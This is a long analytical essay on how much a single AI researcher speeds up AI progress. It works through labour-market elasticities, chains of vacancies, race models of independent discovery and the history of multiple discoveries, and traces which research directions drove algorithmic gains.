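Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers, a demand elasticity of 1 and a supply elasticity of 0.5. If pay rose by 1 per cent, employers would cut 100 posts and 50 more people would join, which would close a gap of 150. If one researcher stays away, pay has to rise by only a 150th as much to close the gap. On average, employers would then cut 0.67 of a post and newcomers would fill the other 0.33.

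| Demand elasticity | Supply elasticity 0.5 | Supply elasticity 1 | Supply elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

When one researcher stays away, the number of researchers employed falls by between zero and one. It does not fall at all if the number of posts is fixed whatever the salary, as it nearly is for trainee doctors and barristers in Britain, or if a tiny pay rise would attract any number of equally good candidates. It falls by one if employers hire everyone who qualifies at the going salary, or if nobody else can do the work at any salary.

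According to 80,000 Hours, most employers ignore a change as small as one withdrawal among thousands, but any such change might be the one that makes a firm adjust its hiring. If 1,000 withdrawals would eliminate 667 posts, the expected loss from each is 0.67 of a post, even if most have no effect and a few have a large one.

Published elasticities are a poor guide to AI research. The best-known studies that 80,000 Hours cites find that total employment responds to pay with an elasticity between 0.13 and 0.45, but they mostly measure whether people work at all, and changing occupation is easier than leaving work. One study estimated a supply elasticity of 1.4 for teachers at a single school in Norway. A single employer can attract staff from its neighbours, which an entire occupation cannot do, so the elasticity depends on how broadly the market is defined. For the pace of AI development,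 the relevant supply is people who would enter AI research from outside the field.

80,000 Hours suggests that one more entrant adds less than half a job in fields where skills transfer easily, such as banking; between half a job and a full job in fields that people strongly prefer to work in, such as charities; and nearly a full job in highly specialised work. AI research has features of all three. Software engineers move in and out of it, many researchers would stay for less money, and few people know how to manage a very large training run. So 0.67 is a reasonable figure, but only a guess, and it reduces the 17.5 minutes to about 12.

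### The chain of vacancies

The formula assumes that all researchers are equally good and that replacements start at once. Suppose instead that a developer takes three months to find a substitute who is nine tenths as productive as the researcher who declined. Over three years, the developer loses all of her work for the first three months and a tenth of it for the other 33, which adds up to 6.3 months of her work, or 18 per cent of the total.

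When a researcher stays away, the field may lose much more than the developer that would have hired her. Her substitute probably worked for another AI company, which then has a vacancy and may fill it from a third. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, called this the "Iteration Effect" and used it to criticise analyses that compare a person only with her immediate replacement.

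Suppose that a researcher declines a job at an AI company, which instead hires someone from a second AI company, which replaces that person with someone from a third. The third company hires someone from outside AI who is half as productive as the researcher who declined. If each company takes three months to hire, then over 36 months the field loses all of her work for the first nine months, because the first two hires only move between AI companies, and half of it for the remaining 27. The total loss is 22.5 months of her work, or 63 per cent. The quality of the people who move between companies doesn't change the field's loss, since each company's gain is another's loss, but the gap between her and the newcomer does.

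A chain can also end when an employer gives up on filling its vacancy. With the elasticities used above, two-thirds of chains end that way and the rest end with a newcomer. If the newcomers are like the one in the example, the expected loss is 88 per cent of the researcher's work, which brings the 12 minutes back up to about 15.

That calculation assumes that people are equally productive wherever they work. If the leading developer recruits from a company in fifth place, progress on the best systems slows less than progress in the field as a whole. If it recruits from a university instead, the field loses research that everyone could have used.

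A researcher who accepts an offer also displaces the person who would otherwise have had the job. *Replaceability with differing priorities* points out that this person may then work towards quite different goals. AI research gains a researcher if the displaced candidate joins a rival developer, but only exchanges one for another if he goes back to physics.

### When chips limit the number of posts

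A company that is short of experimental compute may hire only as many people as its chips can keep busy. The number of jobs would then stay the same whether more people applied or one refused, so the company's demand elasticity would be close to zero. It would replace everyone who leaves, and the only losses would come from the delay and the difference in quality.

Those losses may matter little, because extra labour adds little research at such a company. But a substitute with worse judgement about which experiments to run wastes chips that the absent researcher would have used well, and the company cannot make up for that by hiring someone else to write code.

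An employer that leaves a researcher's post empty can spend her salary on chips instead. If the salary matched the value of her work, the chips would make up for almost all of the lost research. The field as a whole can replace her this way only if chip makers produce more chips. During a shortage, a competitor would otherwise have bought the company's extra chips.

### The debate in career advice

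The argument became influential through people who wanted to choose careers that do the most good. The philosopher William MacAskill used it to support "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference* (MacAskill, 2014) compares this with working for a charity. MacAskill argues that someone else would probably fill the charity post, but a banker's replacement would probably not give the money away. Replaceability is one of his four arguments for earning to give, and he also considers the objection that a lucrative but morally controversial job does harm.

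In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn disputes the view that taking an unethical job does no net harm because somebody else would take it. He argues that many firms hire everyone who meets their standard, as he says the trading firm Jane Street does, rather than filling a fixed number of posts, so each qualified person who stays away leaves them with one fewer employee.

A commenter called Paul replied that the standard itself depends on supply. As more people enter finance, each additional hire is worth less and firms become choosier. When people leave, firms relax their standards. The standard looks fixed to people inside a firm, but over time hiring roughly follows supply and demand. An AI developer that hires everyone above its standard this month could likewise lower the standard if too many candidates declined.

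Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, also responding to Kuhn, estimated that one more applicant in an ordinary labour market adds between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job, and said his organisation had never claimed that a harmful job has no net effect. However, in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours admitted that some early material had suggested that people's direct impact is typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. It also apologised because the argument might have discouraged people too much from joining organisations that do valuable work.

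80,000 Hours still accepted that a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations has saved fewer than 100 lives if another surgeon would have performed some of them. But this doesn't show how many fewer, and half of a large benefit or harm is still large. 80,000 Hours also noted that employers often find it hard to hire and that the best candidate may be much better than the next. It suggested that candidates ask an employer what it would do if it could not hire them. An AI researcher with an offer can ask this too, although a recruiter has an incentive to tell her that she is irreplaceable.

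The argument that someone else would do the work anyway is hard to apply selectively. A researcher might join an AI developer believing that her work on capabilities would happen without her but that her good influence on the company would not. Both can be true if the next candidate is an equally good engineer who cares less about safety. But she has to compare herself with the same substitute on both counts, and if she is a much better engineer, she also speeds up capabilities.

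### How scarce candidates are in 2026

Anthropic added more than 60 people a week in the year to September 2026, and OpenAI's plan for 2026 required about 90 a week from March. At these rates, a company that loses one candidate will hire somebody else the same day.

The person who fills a researcher's place might have joined the company anyway. If the company has a long list of good candidates and a fixed hiring target, the next candidate on the list replaces anyone who refuses. If it is already hiring every qualified person it can find, a refusal leaves it one person short at the end of the year. Both kinds of company can grow quickly, so staff numbers don't show which kind a company is. Those numbers also include sales and operations posts, which may be much easier to fill than research posts.

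The chip shortage that Forethought's interviewees described in 2024 suggests that there were fewer research jobs than candidates. But companies would be unlikely to keep expanding this fast if additional researchers contributed almost nothing, unless most of the new hires do other work. The very high pay of a few researchers suggests that top researchers are scarce. Whoever replaces one is also likely to leave the longest chain of vacancies behind.

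For some jobs, the substitute no longer has to be a person. Since Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, the company can probably cover much of a departing programmer's routine work by running more agents. That makes the supply of such work very elastic. More agents help much less when the person who leaves decided which experiments to run.

Hiring records would be better evidence than staff numbers. A developer could check how long its research posts stay open and how often candidates decline offers. To estimate the quality gap, it could compare the later work of its first-choice hires with that of people it hired only after someone else declined.

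### If the leading developers closed

People also argue that if OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic shut down, other companies would replace them. The elasticity formula is of little use here because it describes small changes, and losing three leading developers would alter pay, investment and the supply of chips all at once.

Those who expect rapid replacement point out that the chips would still exist, that thousands of experienced people would be looking for work, and that investors have seen what the systems can do. Computing also keeps getting cheaper, so more groups can afford to try to match any given system. Most famous inventors had several people close behind them, as Alexander Graham Bell did with the telephone.

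Those who expect a long delay argue that building the most advanced AI is more like the Manhattan Project, which needed money, talent and a shared purpose in one organisation, than like inventing the telephone. The founders of the leading developers pursued general AI when most investors considered it a fringe idea. If their companies closed, the staff might scatter among smaller firms, each with fewer chips and a product to build that would make money sooner.

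Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, doubts that economic incentives are as powerful as the replacement argument requires. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she notes that Alexander Fleming saw mould kill bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial diseases killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. She also lists valuable technologies that societies have deliberately held back, including nuclear energy and the genetic modification of humans. Countries have barely pursued human genetic modification, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it.

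The penicillin example applies less well to AI in 2026 because nobody had yet shown that the mould would make a usable drug, whereas AI developers that shut down would leave behind a proven product with paying customers. The claim that only a few believers take advanced AI seriously is also harder to defend now that Anthropic has filed for a stock-market listing. In Grace's examples of deliberate restraint, a law or a strong social norm often held the technology back. Laws and norms apply to newcomers as well as to existing companies, but a voluntary closure does not bind anyone else.

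The length of the delay therefore depends on why the three companies closed. If a law closed them and applied equally to their successors, the delay could last as long as the law. If they closed voluntarily, the delay would depend mainly on how far behind the next developer was. If it was nine months behind and progressed as fast as the leaders had, every later capability would arrive nine months late. Hiring the leaders' staff and taking over their chips would shorten that delay. But if the next developer had kept up largely by copying the leaders, it would slow down once they were gone, and the delay would grow.

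## Counting by research direction: how long until someone else finds it

An employer can fill a researcher's post within three months while nobody takes up the question she was working on. Suppose two researchers each find a method that halves the compute needed for a given level of capability. The first belongs to one of twenty groups working on a problem the whole field considers important. The second works alone on a problem most of her colleagues consider a dead end. Without these two researchers, one of the other nineteen groups would probably have found the first method within months, while the second might have stayed unknown for years. The headcount measure gives both researchers equal weight despite this difference.

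The direction measure is based on this lead time, the time between a discovery and the moment someone else would have made it.

### A race between independent groups

In the simplest model, *n* groups work independently on the same problem. In any short period each group has the same small chance of solving it, equivalent to a rate of *m* a year, so a group on its own needs 1/*m* years on average. Together, *n* groups need 1/(*nm*) years to reach the first solution. Once one group has won, its expected lead over the next is the time that the other *n* − 1 groups would still have needed:

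lead time = 1/((*n* − 1)*m*)

Past effort doesn't count in this model, so the expected lead is the same however long the race has been going on.

Before anyone has won, one group's expected effect is smaller, because it may lose. The effect is the average wait without that group minus the average wait with it:

1/((*n* − 1)*m*) − 1/(*nm*) = 1/(*n*(*n* − 1)*m*)

This equals the winner's lead multiplied by the group's one-in-*n* chance of winning.

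Suppose five groups are working on a problem that each would take four years on average to solve alone (a rate of 0.25 a year). The winner's expected lead is 1 year, and one group's expected effect is 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. With two groups at the same rate, the lead is 4 years and the effect 2 years. With twenty groups, the lead is eleven weeks and the effect less than four days. The lead is useful for looking back on a finished race, but the expected effect is the right measure for deciding whether to enter one.

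If only one group is working on a problem, the formula gives an infinite lead. In practice somebody else would eventually turn to the problem, so it is better to estimate the combined rate at which everyone else would find the idea. The lead is one divided by that rate, as long as the rate stays constant. In AI the rate probably rises, because the field is growing. In the last column of the table, the rate triples each year, in line with the growth in research effort that Cunningham and colleagues assume.

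| Combined rate at which others would find the idea | Expected lead at a constant rate | Expected lead if the rate triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 a year | 1 year | 7 months |
| 0.25 a year | 4 years | 15 months |
| 0.1 a year | 10 years | 23 months |
| 0.025 a year | 40 years | 3 years |

Growth shortens the long leads most. At a constant rate, the longest lead in the table is forty times as long as the shortest, but with growth it is about five times as long. This holds only if neglected problems get their share of the new researchers. If they all work on popular problems, a neglected idea can stay unknown for much longer than three years.

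Real groups are rarely independent. If five laboratories read the same papers, hire from the same universities and abandon whatever research the leading one abandons, they may count as only two independent searches. The expected lead is then four years instead of one. Copying also distorts leads measured from publication dates. If a rival matches a discovery three months later because it read the paper, those three months measure how long copying took, not how long the rival would have needed to make the discovery independently.

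A mistaken assumption shared by all the rivals can lengthen the lead too. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the four rivals in the five-group race share such an assumption and will need ten years to drop it. The expected lead is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2 years, double the earlier figure, although in nine cases out of ten it is still one year. The model can also overestimate the lead. If an idea depends on a new chip or dataset, nobody can find it until that exists, and then several groups may find it within weeks of each other.

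### From lead time to delay

If a field triples its algorithmic efficiency every year, an idea that multiplies efficiency by *k* equals ln *k* / ln 3 years of algorithmic progress. Without the idea, the field's algorithms would be that far behind until someone else found it. For the best systems, the lag would be shorter, because training compute also grows (4.5-fold a year in this table).

| Gain in efficiency (*k*) | Algorithmic progress it is worth | Delay in the best systems while the idea is missing |
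|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 32 days | 13 days |
| 1.3 | 87 days | 37 days |
| 2 | 7.6 months | 97 days |
| 10 | 2.1 years | 10.6 months |

Suppose a researcher finds a method that doubles efficiency, and another group would have found it a year later. Without her, a capability that her method makes possible on the day she finds it would arrive 97 days late. So would every capability that follows over the next nine months or so. The delay then shrinks for later capabilities and reaches zero a year after her discovery, when the other group would have found the method.

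The delay cannot be longer than the first group's lead over the runner-up. In the race between twenty groups, the runner-up finds the method about 77 days after the first group, so no capability is more than about 77 days late, even though the method is worth 97 days. These figures assume that every developer adopts a new method immediately, but in practice developers would first have to test it and train new models.

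If other researchers would have built on the idea, some of the loss remains long after someone else finds it. For example, a line of research might supply a fifth of all algorithmic progress, with each improvement depending on the one before. If that line starts a year late and then moves at its usual pace, algorithms stay 2.4 months behind and the best systems stay about a month behind.

Other researchers' responses can reduce the loss or add to it. They may get much the same gain from a different method, in which case the field loses only the difference between the two. But a published solution also frees the other groups working on the problem. If the first of five groups to solve it had never existed, the other four would have spent up to another year on it, and the field would also have lost whatever else they would have done in that time. This extra loss doesn't arise if the first group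 keeps its solution secret, because the others continue searching either way.

### How often people find the same thing

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that once an invention's preconditions exist, it is inevitable and does not depend on any single inventor.

The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, noted that scholars had repeatedly rediscovered the idea of multiple discovery over the centuries. He thought discoveries became "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools had accumulated and enough investigators were working on the problem. In 1961, in a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he had made the stronger claim that all discoveries are in principle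 multiples, so single discoveries need explaining rather than multiple ones. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, many of whose findings remained unknown after his death until other people rediscovered them.

A neglected problem does not meet Merton's condition that enough investigators must have turned to it. A list of multiple discoveries also cannot show how common they are, because it leaves out discoveries that only one person made.

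The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton treats chance as the primary cause of discovery, while logic, genius and the spirit of the age raise or lower the odds. In the simplest chance model, many people try each idea and each attempt has a small probability of success, so the number of discoverers per idea follows a Poisson distribution. If ideas average one discoverer each, nobody finds 37 per cent of them, one person finds another 37 per cent, and two or more people find the remaining 26 per cent. Chance alone could therefore produce many multiple discoveries while leaving over a third of ideas undiscovered. Simonton simulated several versions of the model, including some in which researchers hear about each other's successes and failures. The versions produced similar distributions of multiple discoveries but different numbers of undiscovered ideas, and no historical record can show which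 number is right.

Researchers need a complete set of projects to measure how common duplication is. *How common is independent discovery?*, by Matt Clancy, reviews several attempts to find one. In 1966 Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 scientists and mathematicians. Nearly two-thirds said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened to their current project. If projects were on average half finished, the risk of being beaten was about 2.5 per cent per project. The rate is far lower for patents. Until 2013 the US patent office held proceedings to decide who had invented something first, and the 1,329 decisions from 1998 to 2014 correspond to about 0.02 per cent of successful applications.

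*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses better data, from structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require researchers to upload each structure to a public archive, which keeps it confidential until publication, usually two to six months later. If two teams upload the same or a very similar protein before either result is public, neither can have copied the other's entry. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races among 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017. The races involved 3,279 projects, or 5 per cent of the total.

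In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team uploaded its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before the Leiden team, and its result became public in June, two months before Leiden's. The Leiden team described the two results as essentially identical. Without the Irvine team, other scientists would probably have waited about two months longer for the result.

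Clancy converts rates like these into the odds of rediscovery. If someone else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing an idea each year, the chance that nobody will do so within twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent. His calculation assumes that a project takes a year. If it takes two, the yearly chance halves, and the chance that nobody else publishes the idea within twenty years rises to between 74 and 82 per cent.

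For structural biology, those yearly rates are probably too low. The losing teams' projects make up 2.5 per cent of Hill and Stein's sample, but those teams lost within a window of only two to six months, which corresponds to 5 to 15 per cent a year. At a constant rate, the expected lead would be 7 to 20 years. Even this estimate may be too long, because the archive has no record of teams that gave up before uploading anything.

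These averages give minor and major ideas the same weight, but important ideas attract more competitors. According to Clancy, the most popular group of similar proteins receives almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that several teams solved at once received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest. If an important idea has a 10 per cent chance of rediscovery each year, there is a 12 per cent chance that nobody finds it within twenty years. Clancy concludes that major ideas would be found without their original discoverers, but minor ones might not be. Important ideas are less likely to be rediscovered if their importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

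Wars and closed borders have occasionally separated scientists for long enough to test this. After the First World War broke out, references to enemy countries' research fell by 85 per cent relative to their earlier share, and the two sides' research topics grew less similar each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole subfields that American mathematicians worked on much less. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years, and nobody he asked in America could help, but Soviet scientists had worked extensively on such problems. But Clancy doubts that the split was complete, since American mathematics did not change dramatically when the Soviet work became available. The most important results may have crossed the border anyway, or Americans may have found them independently.

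Determining a protein's structure has one right answer, so it is easy to tell when two teams have found the same thing. In AI, two groups may reach the same efficiency through different methods, which nobody would list as a multiple discovery. Counting only identical discoveries would therefore make an AI researcher's contribution look harder to replace than it is.

### Discoveries ahead of their time

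*Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, argues that researchers who want to make a difference should study discoveries that nobody else was close to making. Nobody seems to have compiled a list of them. One difficulty raised in the discussion is that it is hard to confirm that a discovery was far ahead of its time unless people then neglected it for a long period.

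Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance pass that test, because several other scientists rediscovered them only decades later. But hardly anyone used Mendel's work in the meantime, so a participant in the same discussion doubts that it had much counterfactual effect. Genetics would probably have developed at much the same pace without him, since a long lead speeds up progress only if people use the discovery before others find it.

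It is harder to judge how long others would have taken to match the work of Albert Einstein or Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Other scientists accepted their work quickly, which may mean that their fields were ready for it and that somebody else was close behind. If so, that person had little reason to finish or publish after being beaten, and historians may never learn about them. Hill and Stein point out that scientists who lose a race often abandon the project, and most fields have no archive of finished but unpublished work.

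There is some evidence that news of a discovery stops other people from repeating it. Clancy reports that when the US patent office began to publish applications after 18 months, instead of waiting until it granted the patent, the number of later applications that conflicted with pending ones fell by 5 to 15 per cent.

A researcher's lead looks longer than it was when no record survives of others who nearly made the same discovery. Lists of multiple discoveries make leads look shorter, because they include only ideas that at least two people found. To estimate one researcher's lead, a historian has to look for unfinished attempts in sources such as notebooks, letters and grant applications.

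### Why researchers crowd together

Promising problems attract more researchers, and economists have asked whether they attract too many. Hopenhayn and Squintani's *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021) begins with two researchers and two problems. Suppose one problem is worth 2 and the other 1. A researcher working alone on either solves it with probability 3/8, and two working on the same problem solve it with probability only 1/2, because they partly duplicate each other's work.

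If both choose the more valuable problem, their expected reward is 1 in total, or 0.5 each. Neither wants to switch, because the other problem offers only 0.375. But the second researcher raises the chance of solving the valuable problem by 1/8, which is worth 0.25. The rest of her 0.5 comes out of her colleague's expected reward. She would add more value by working on the neglected problem, but her own expected reward would be lower.

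The race model has a similar gap between reward and effect. A group in a race of twenty is a quarter as likely to win as a group in a race of five, but has only a nineteenth as much effect on the date of discovery.

Hopenhayn and Squintani extend the argument to many problems. Researchers join the problems they expect to reward them most, until crowding makes every active problem equally rewarding. In one version of the model, where researchers cannot change problems, the best allocation of researchers would produce up to about 20 per cent more value than the one their own choices produce. Crowding can waste more value when researchers can move between problems, because someone who solves a problem forces everyone else working on it to start again elsewhere. Researchers also rush to solve the best problems now, although most of the value would still be there next year. The bias towards popular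 problems disappears in one special case, where researchers do not duplicate each other's work and can change problems without loss.

Some evidence from structural biology supports the model's assumption that rewards determine what people work on. Carolyn Stein (2021) found in her doctoral thesis that proteins with more scientific potential attract more competition, and that teams finish work on them faster and at lower quality. These patterns were weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first.

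Scientists also overestimate how likely they are to lose a race and how much losing hurts them. Structural biologists who answered Hill and Stein's survey put the risk of being beaten between submission and publication at 27 per cent, when it was about 3 per cent. They expected the losing paper to receive 59 per cent fewer citations than the winner, but the difference was 21 per cent. If fear of losing keeps some scientists away from popular proteins, more accurate beliefs might make the crowding worse.

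Acemoglu (2010), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, gives another reason for neglect, which applies even to a researcher with no current competitors on her problem. She divides her time between a technology that people already use and one that may replace it. She profits immediately from improving the first, but profits from improving the second only after the market switches, and by then someone else may have improved on her work and taken the reward. Society still benefits from her work in that case, because the later version builds on it.

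For example, suppose there is an even chance of a switch and an even chance that someone else improves on her work first. Suppose also that her chance of success is the square root of the share of time she spends, and that each improvement raises quality by 20 per cent. She then gives the future technology 4 per cent of her time, while 11 per cent would be best for society. If someone is certain to improve on her work first, she gives it no time. Acemoglu suggests that researchers with unusual tastes or beliefs partly correct this shortfall, because they work on the future technology anyway. If one of them leaves, her replacement may well have more conventional interests and work on the current technology instead.

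High rewards can favour quick projects as well as valuable ones. In *The direction of innovation*, Bryan and Lemus (2017) show that firms race towards easy but less valuable inventions, and also choose difficult ones when these let them keep a larger share of the value. In *Crises and the Direction of Innovation*, Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2020) use a case study of Covid-19 research to argue that the high value of a treatment or vaccine drew in more firms, and that the added competition shifted effort towards less promising projects that firms could finish sooner. A rush of money into AI could have the same effect, bringing in more people but putting a larger share of them to work on improvements that take a few months.

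In these models, an additional researcher on a crowded problem usually adds less than she earns, and her salary or fame is a poor guide to her effect on the pace of AI development. If she leaves and her employer assigns her replacement to the same problem, the number of groups working on it stays the same and her departure has no effect on the pace. A researcher who leaves a neglected problem is less likely to be replaced by someone who works on it.

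A neglected problem can be the better choice even if it probably has no solution, although many problems are rightly neglected because they lead nowhere. Suppose a researcher can become the twentieth competitor on a problem that certainly has a solution, or the second on one with only a 5 per cent chance of having one. If the solutions would be equally valuable and each competitor would find them at a rate of 0.25 a year, she would bring the solution to the crowded problem forward by about 4 days on average. On the neglected problem, her expected effect would be 5 per cent of two years, or about 37 days. The neglected problem remains the better choice unless its chance of having a solution is below about half a per cent.

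## The research directions behind AI progress and who opened them

The usual way of building language systems has changed several times since 2018. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) traces the sequence from models that developers retrained for each task, to large models that worked from a few examples in a prompt, to models trained on instructions and human feedback, to models that reason at length and use tools. If a few of these changes produced most of the progress, a researcher's effect on the pace of AI development depends mainly on whether she helped start one of them and how much later it would have happened without her.

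### Two changes behind most of the measured gain

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to attribute the efficiency gains in language-model pretraining from 2012 to 2023 to individual inventions. They first ran ablation experiments, replacing the parts of a small modern Transformer one at a time with older equivalents and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same score. Most of the modern parts reduced compute by less than a factor of two. The full set of changes, including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7, so some of the improvements probably overlap.

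In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold for the same period. Small experiments left nearly all of that gain unexplained, so Gundlach and colleagues trained models of different sizes to look for the rest.

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. Some loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly. In the experiments, the rest fell in proportion to *C*^(−0.093) for Transformers and *C*^(−0.067) for LSTMs, where *C* is training compute. An LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to *C*^(0.093/0.067), or about *C*^1.39, to match a Transformer trained with compute *C*. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies the ratio of LSTM to Transformer compute by about 2.4.

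Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets gives a 352-fold gain from the switch to the Transformer. A change in how developers divide compute between model size and training text contributes another factor of 3.7. OpenAI researchers recommended in 2020 putting most extra compute into size, but DeepMind researchers showed in 2022 that size and text should grow together. Everything else in the reconstruction contributes a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, each one's share is measured on a logarithmic scale. The Transformer accounts for 72 per cent, and the two changes together for 88 per cent.

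The total is very uncertain. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight graphics chips. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to 35,860, although the same two changes would still account for most of it. The factor of 3.7 assumes that developers followed the 2020 advice, and for many models outsiders don't know whether they did. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds the dependence on scale plausible but warns against relying on one paper that extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues had looked for changes in the exponents, using data on published models, and found them negligible.

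Data is the main rival explanation. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined each year's public model recipe with each year's public text collection, from 2019 to 2025. At the largest budget tested, better data saved a factor of 12.0 and better models saved a factor of 3.7. The comparison starts two years after the Transformer, so it leaves out the largest change in the other study. It also used small models, which may benefit more from carefully chosen text than large ones do. But it suggests that much of the recent progress came from filtering web pages, work that many people can share.

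### What this does to the headcount measure

In a field of 10,000, the average researcher adds an estimated 17.5 minutes of algorithmic progress a year, if all progress is divided evenly among researchers. If ordinary research produced only the 12 per cent that didn't come from the two large changes, someone who never opens a new direction adds about two minutes. That is probably too low, because the reconstruction falls short of Ho and colleagues' total by a factor of 6.5, and the missing part may consist of better data and many small improvements. Counting all of the missing part as ordinary research raises the 12 per cent to 28 per cent and the two minutes to about five.

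The people who opened the two directions deserve only part of the credit for the rest, because others would eventually have found the same directions and much of the gain came from chips. At the compute levels of 2017, the Transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM. As compute grew, that advantage rose to more than 350-fold by 2023 without another invention. Some measured algorithmic progress would therefore continue even if people stopped having ideas and only trained larger models.

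But training larger models takes a lot of work. Patel and Han argue that many model improvements were valuable mainly because they made large runs possible, by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. The Transformer's growing advantage depends on the engineers who do this, even though their work may add almost nothing to efficiency as the ablations measure it.

Efficiency measurements also miss most of the work of a researcher who opens a direction, because they start only once a capability exists. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI found that training a network to the level of AlexNet, the image-recognition system of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. They point out that such figures leave out the progress that first made the capability possible, which was probably larger.

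### Five directions and their likely lead times

The lead times in this table are guesses based on who else was working on each problem and how much of the solution they already had.

| Direction | Who opened it | Who else was close | Likely lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation (1986) | Three authors | Parker and LeCun, both in 1985 | Under a year |
| Deep networks for images (2012) | Three authors in Toronto | Cireşan's group in Lugano | 1 to 2 years |
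| Transformer (2017) | Eight authors, mostly at Google | A Facebook translation group | 1 to 3 years |
| Scaling language models (2020) | Ten authors of the scaling study and 31 of GPT-3 | Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Baidu | 1 to 3 years |
| Reasoning models (2024) | About twenty principal contributors at OpenAI | DeepSeek, Google, Alibaba | 6 to 12 months |

Backpropagation works out how much each weight in a neural network contributed to an error, so that training can adjust all the weights at once. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying method in 1970, and Paul Werbos described it in his Harvard thesis in 1974. David Parker and Yann LeCun each published a version in 1985, a year before David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous. They may have sped up the algorithm's adoption, though not its discovery, by showing that networks trained this way form useful internal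 representations. Werbos was more than a decade ahead of them but had little effect, since hardly anyone used his version in the meantime.

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs with a yearly competition that began in 2010. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered AlexNet, a deep neural network trained on two consumer graphics cards. Its five best guesses did not include the right label for 15.3 per cent of the images, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Dan Cireşan's group had already won other image-recognition contests in 2011 with similar networks on similar chips, but had not entered this one. Because the dataset was public and the competition ran every year, somebody else would probably have entered a similar network within a year or two. It could have taken longer, since most computer vision specialists distrusted neural networks and Cireşan's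 victories had not changed their minds.

The LSTM processes a passage one word at a time, which leaves much of a graphics chip idle during training. The Transformer processes all the words at once and uses a mechanism called attention to let each word draw on the others. Attention dates from 2014. In May 2017, a month before the Transformer paper, a Facebook group published a translation system that also avoided processing words one at a time, though it relied mainly on a different operation, convolution. Other people had clearly seen the problem, but it is unclear when they would have tried attention alone, or whether a third design would have worked as well.

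At recent growth rates, a 77-fold gain in efficiency equals about 20 months of progress in the best AI systems. If others would have found the Transformer one year later, the wait would have delayed those systems by at most a year. If others would have needed three more years, the systems would have been about 20 months behind until then, or less if a convolutional design had supplied part of the gain.

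Scaling language models depended on a decision to spend money as well as on a discovery. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers reported that a language model's loss falls in a regular way as compute grows, and that year the company released GPT-3, which at 175 billion parameters was ten times the size of any earlier model of its kind. Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had described similar regularities in 2017. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had all trained models with billions of parameters by early 2020, and Google had far more chips than OpenAI, but they were unwilling to spend so much on a model with no obvious product. Several companies built models as large as GPT-3 in 2021, but they had seen GPT-3 by then, so their dates are weak evidence of how long they would have waited without it.

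Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI after his work on AlexNet, has called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). He expects another age of research from 2026. If he is right, the pace of AI progress will depend more on opening new research directions than it did when every developer was following the same known approach.

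Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards chains of reasoning that end in a correct result. OpenAI released a preview of the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. According to *The Institutional Scaling Law* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek previewed its own in November, and its finished model, R1, matched o1 on 20 January 2025, four months after OpenAI's preview. DeepSeek was already pursuing the same research direction, since it had published the reinforcement-learning method behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before anyone outside OpenAI could try o1.

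Four months probably still underestimates OpenAI's lead. The company had been working on the method well before it released anything, and everyone else learned from the release that the method worked. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning is equivalent to a tenfold gain in pretraining compute. At recent growth rates, that equals almost eleven months of progress in the best systems. If OpenAI's lead was six to twelve months, those systems would therefore have arrived later by roughly the length of that lead without its work.

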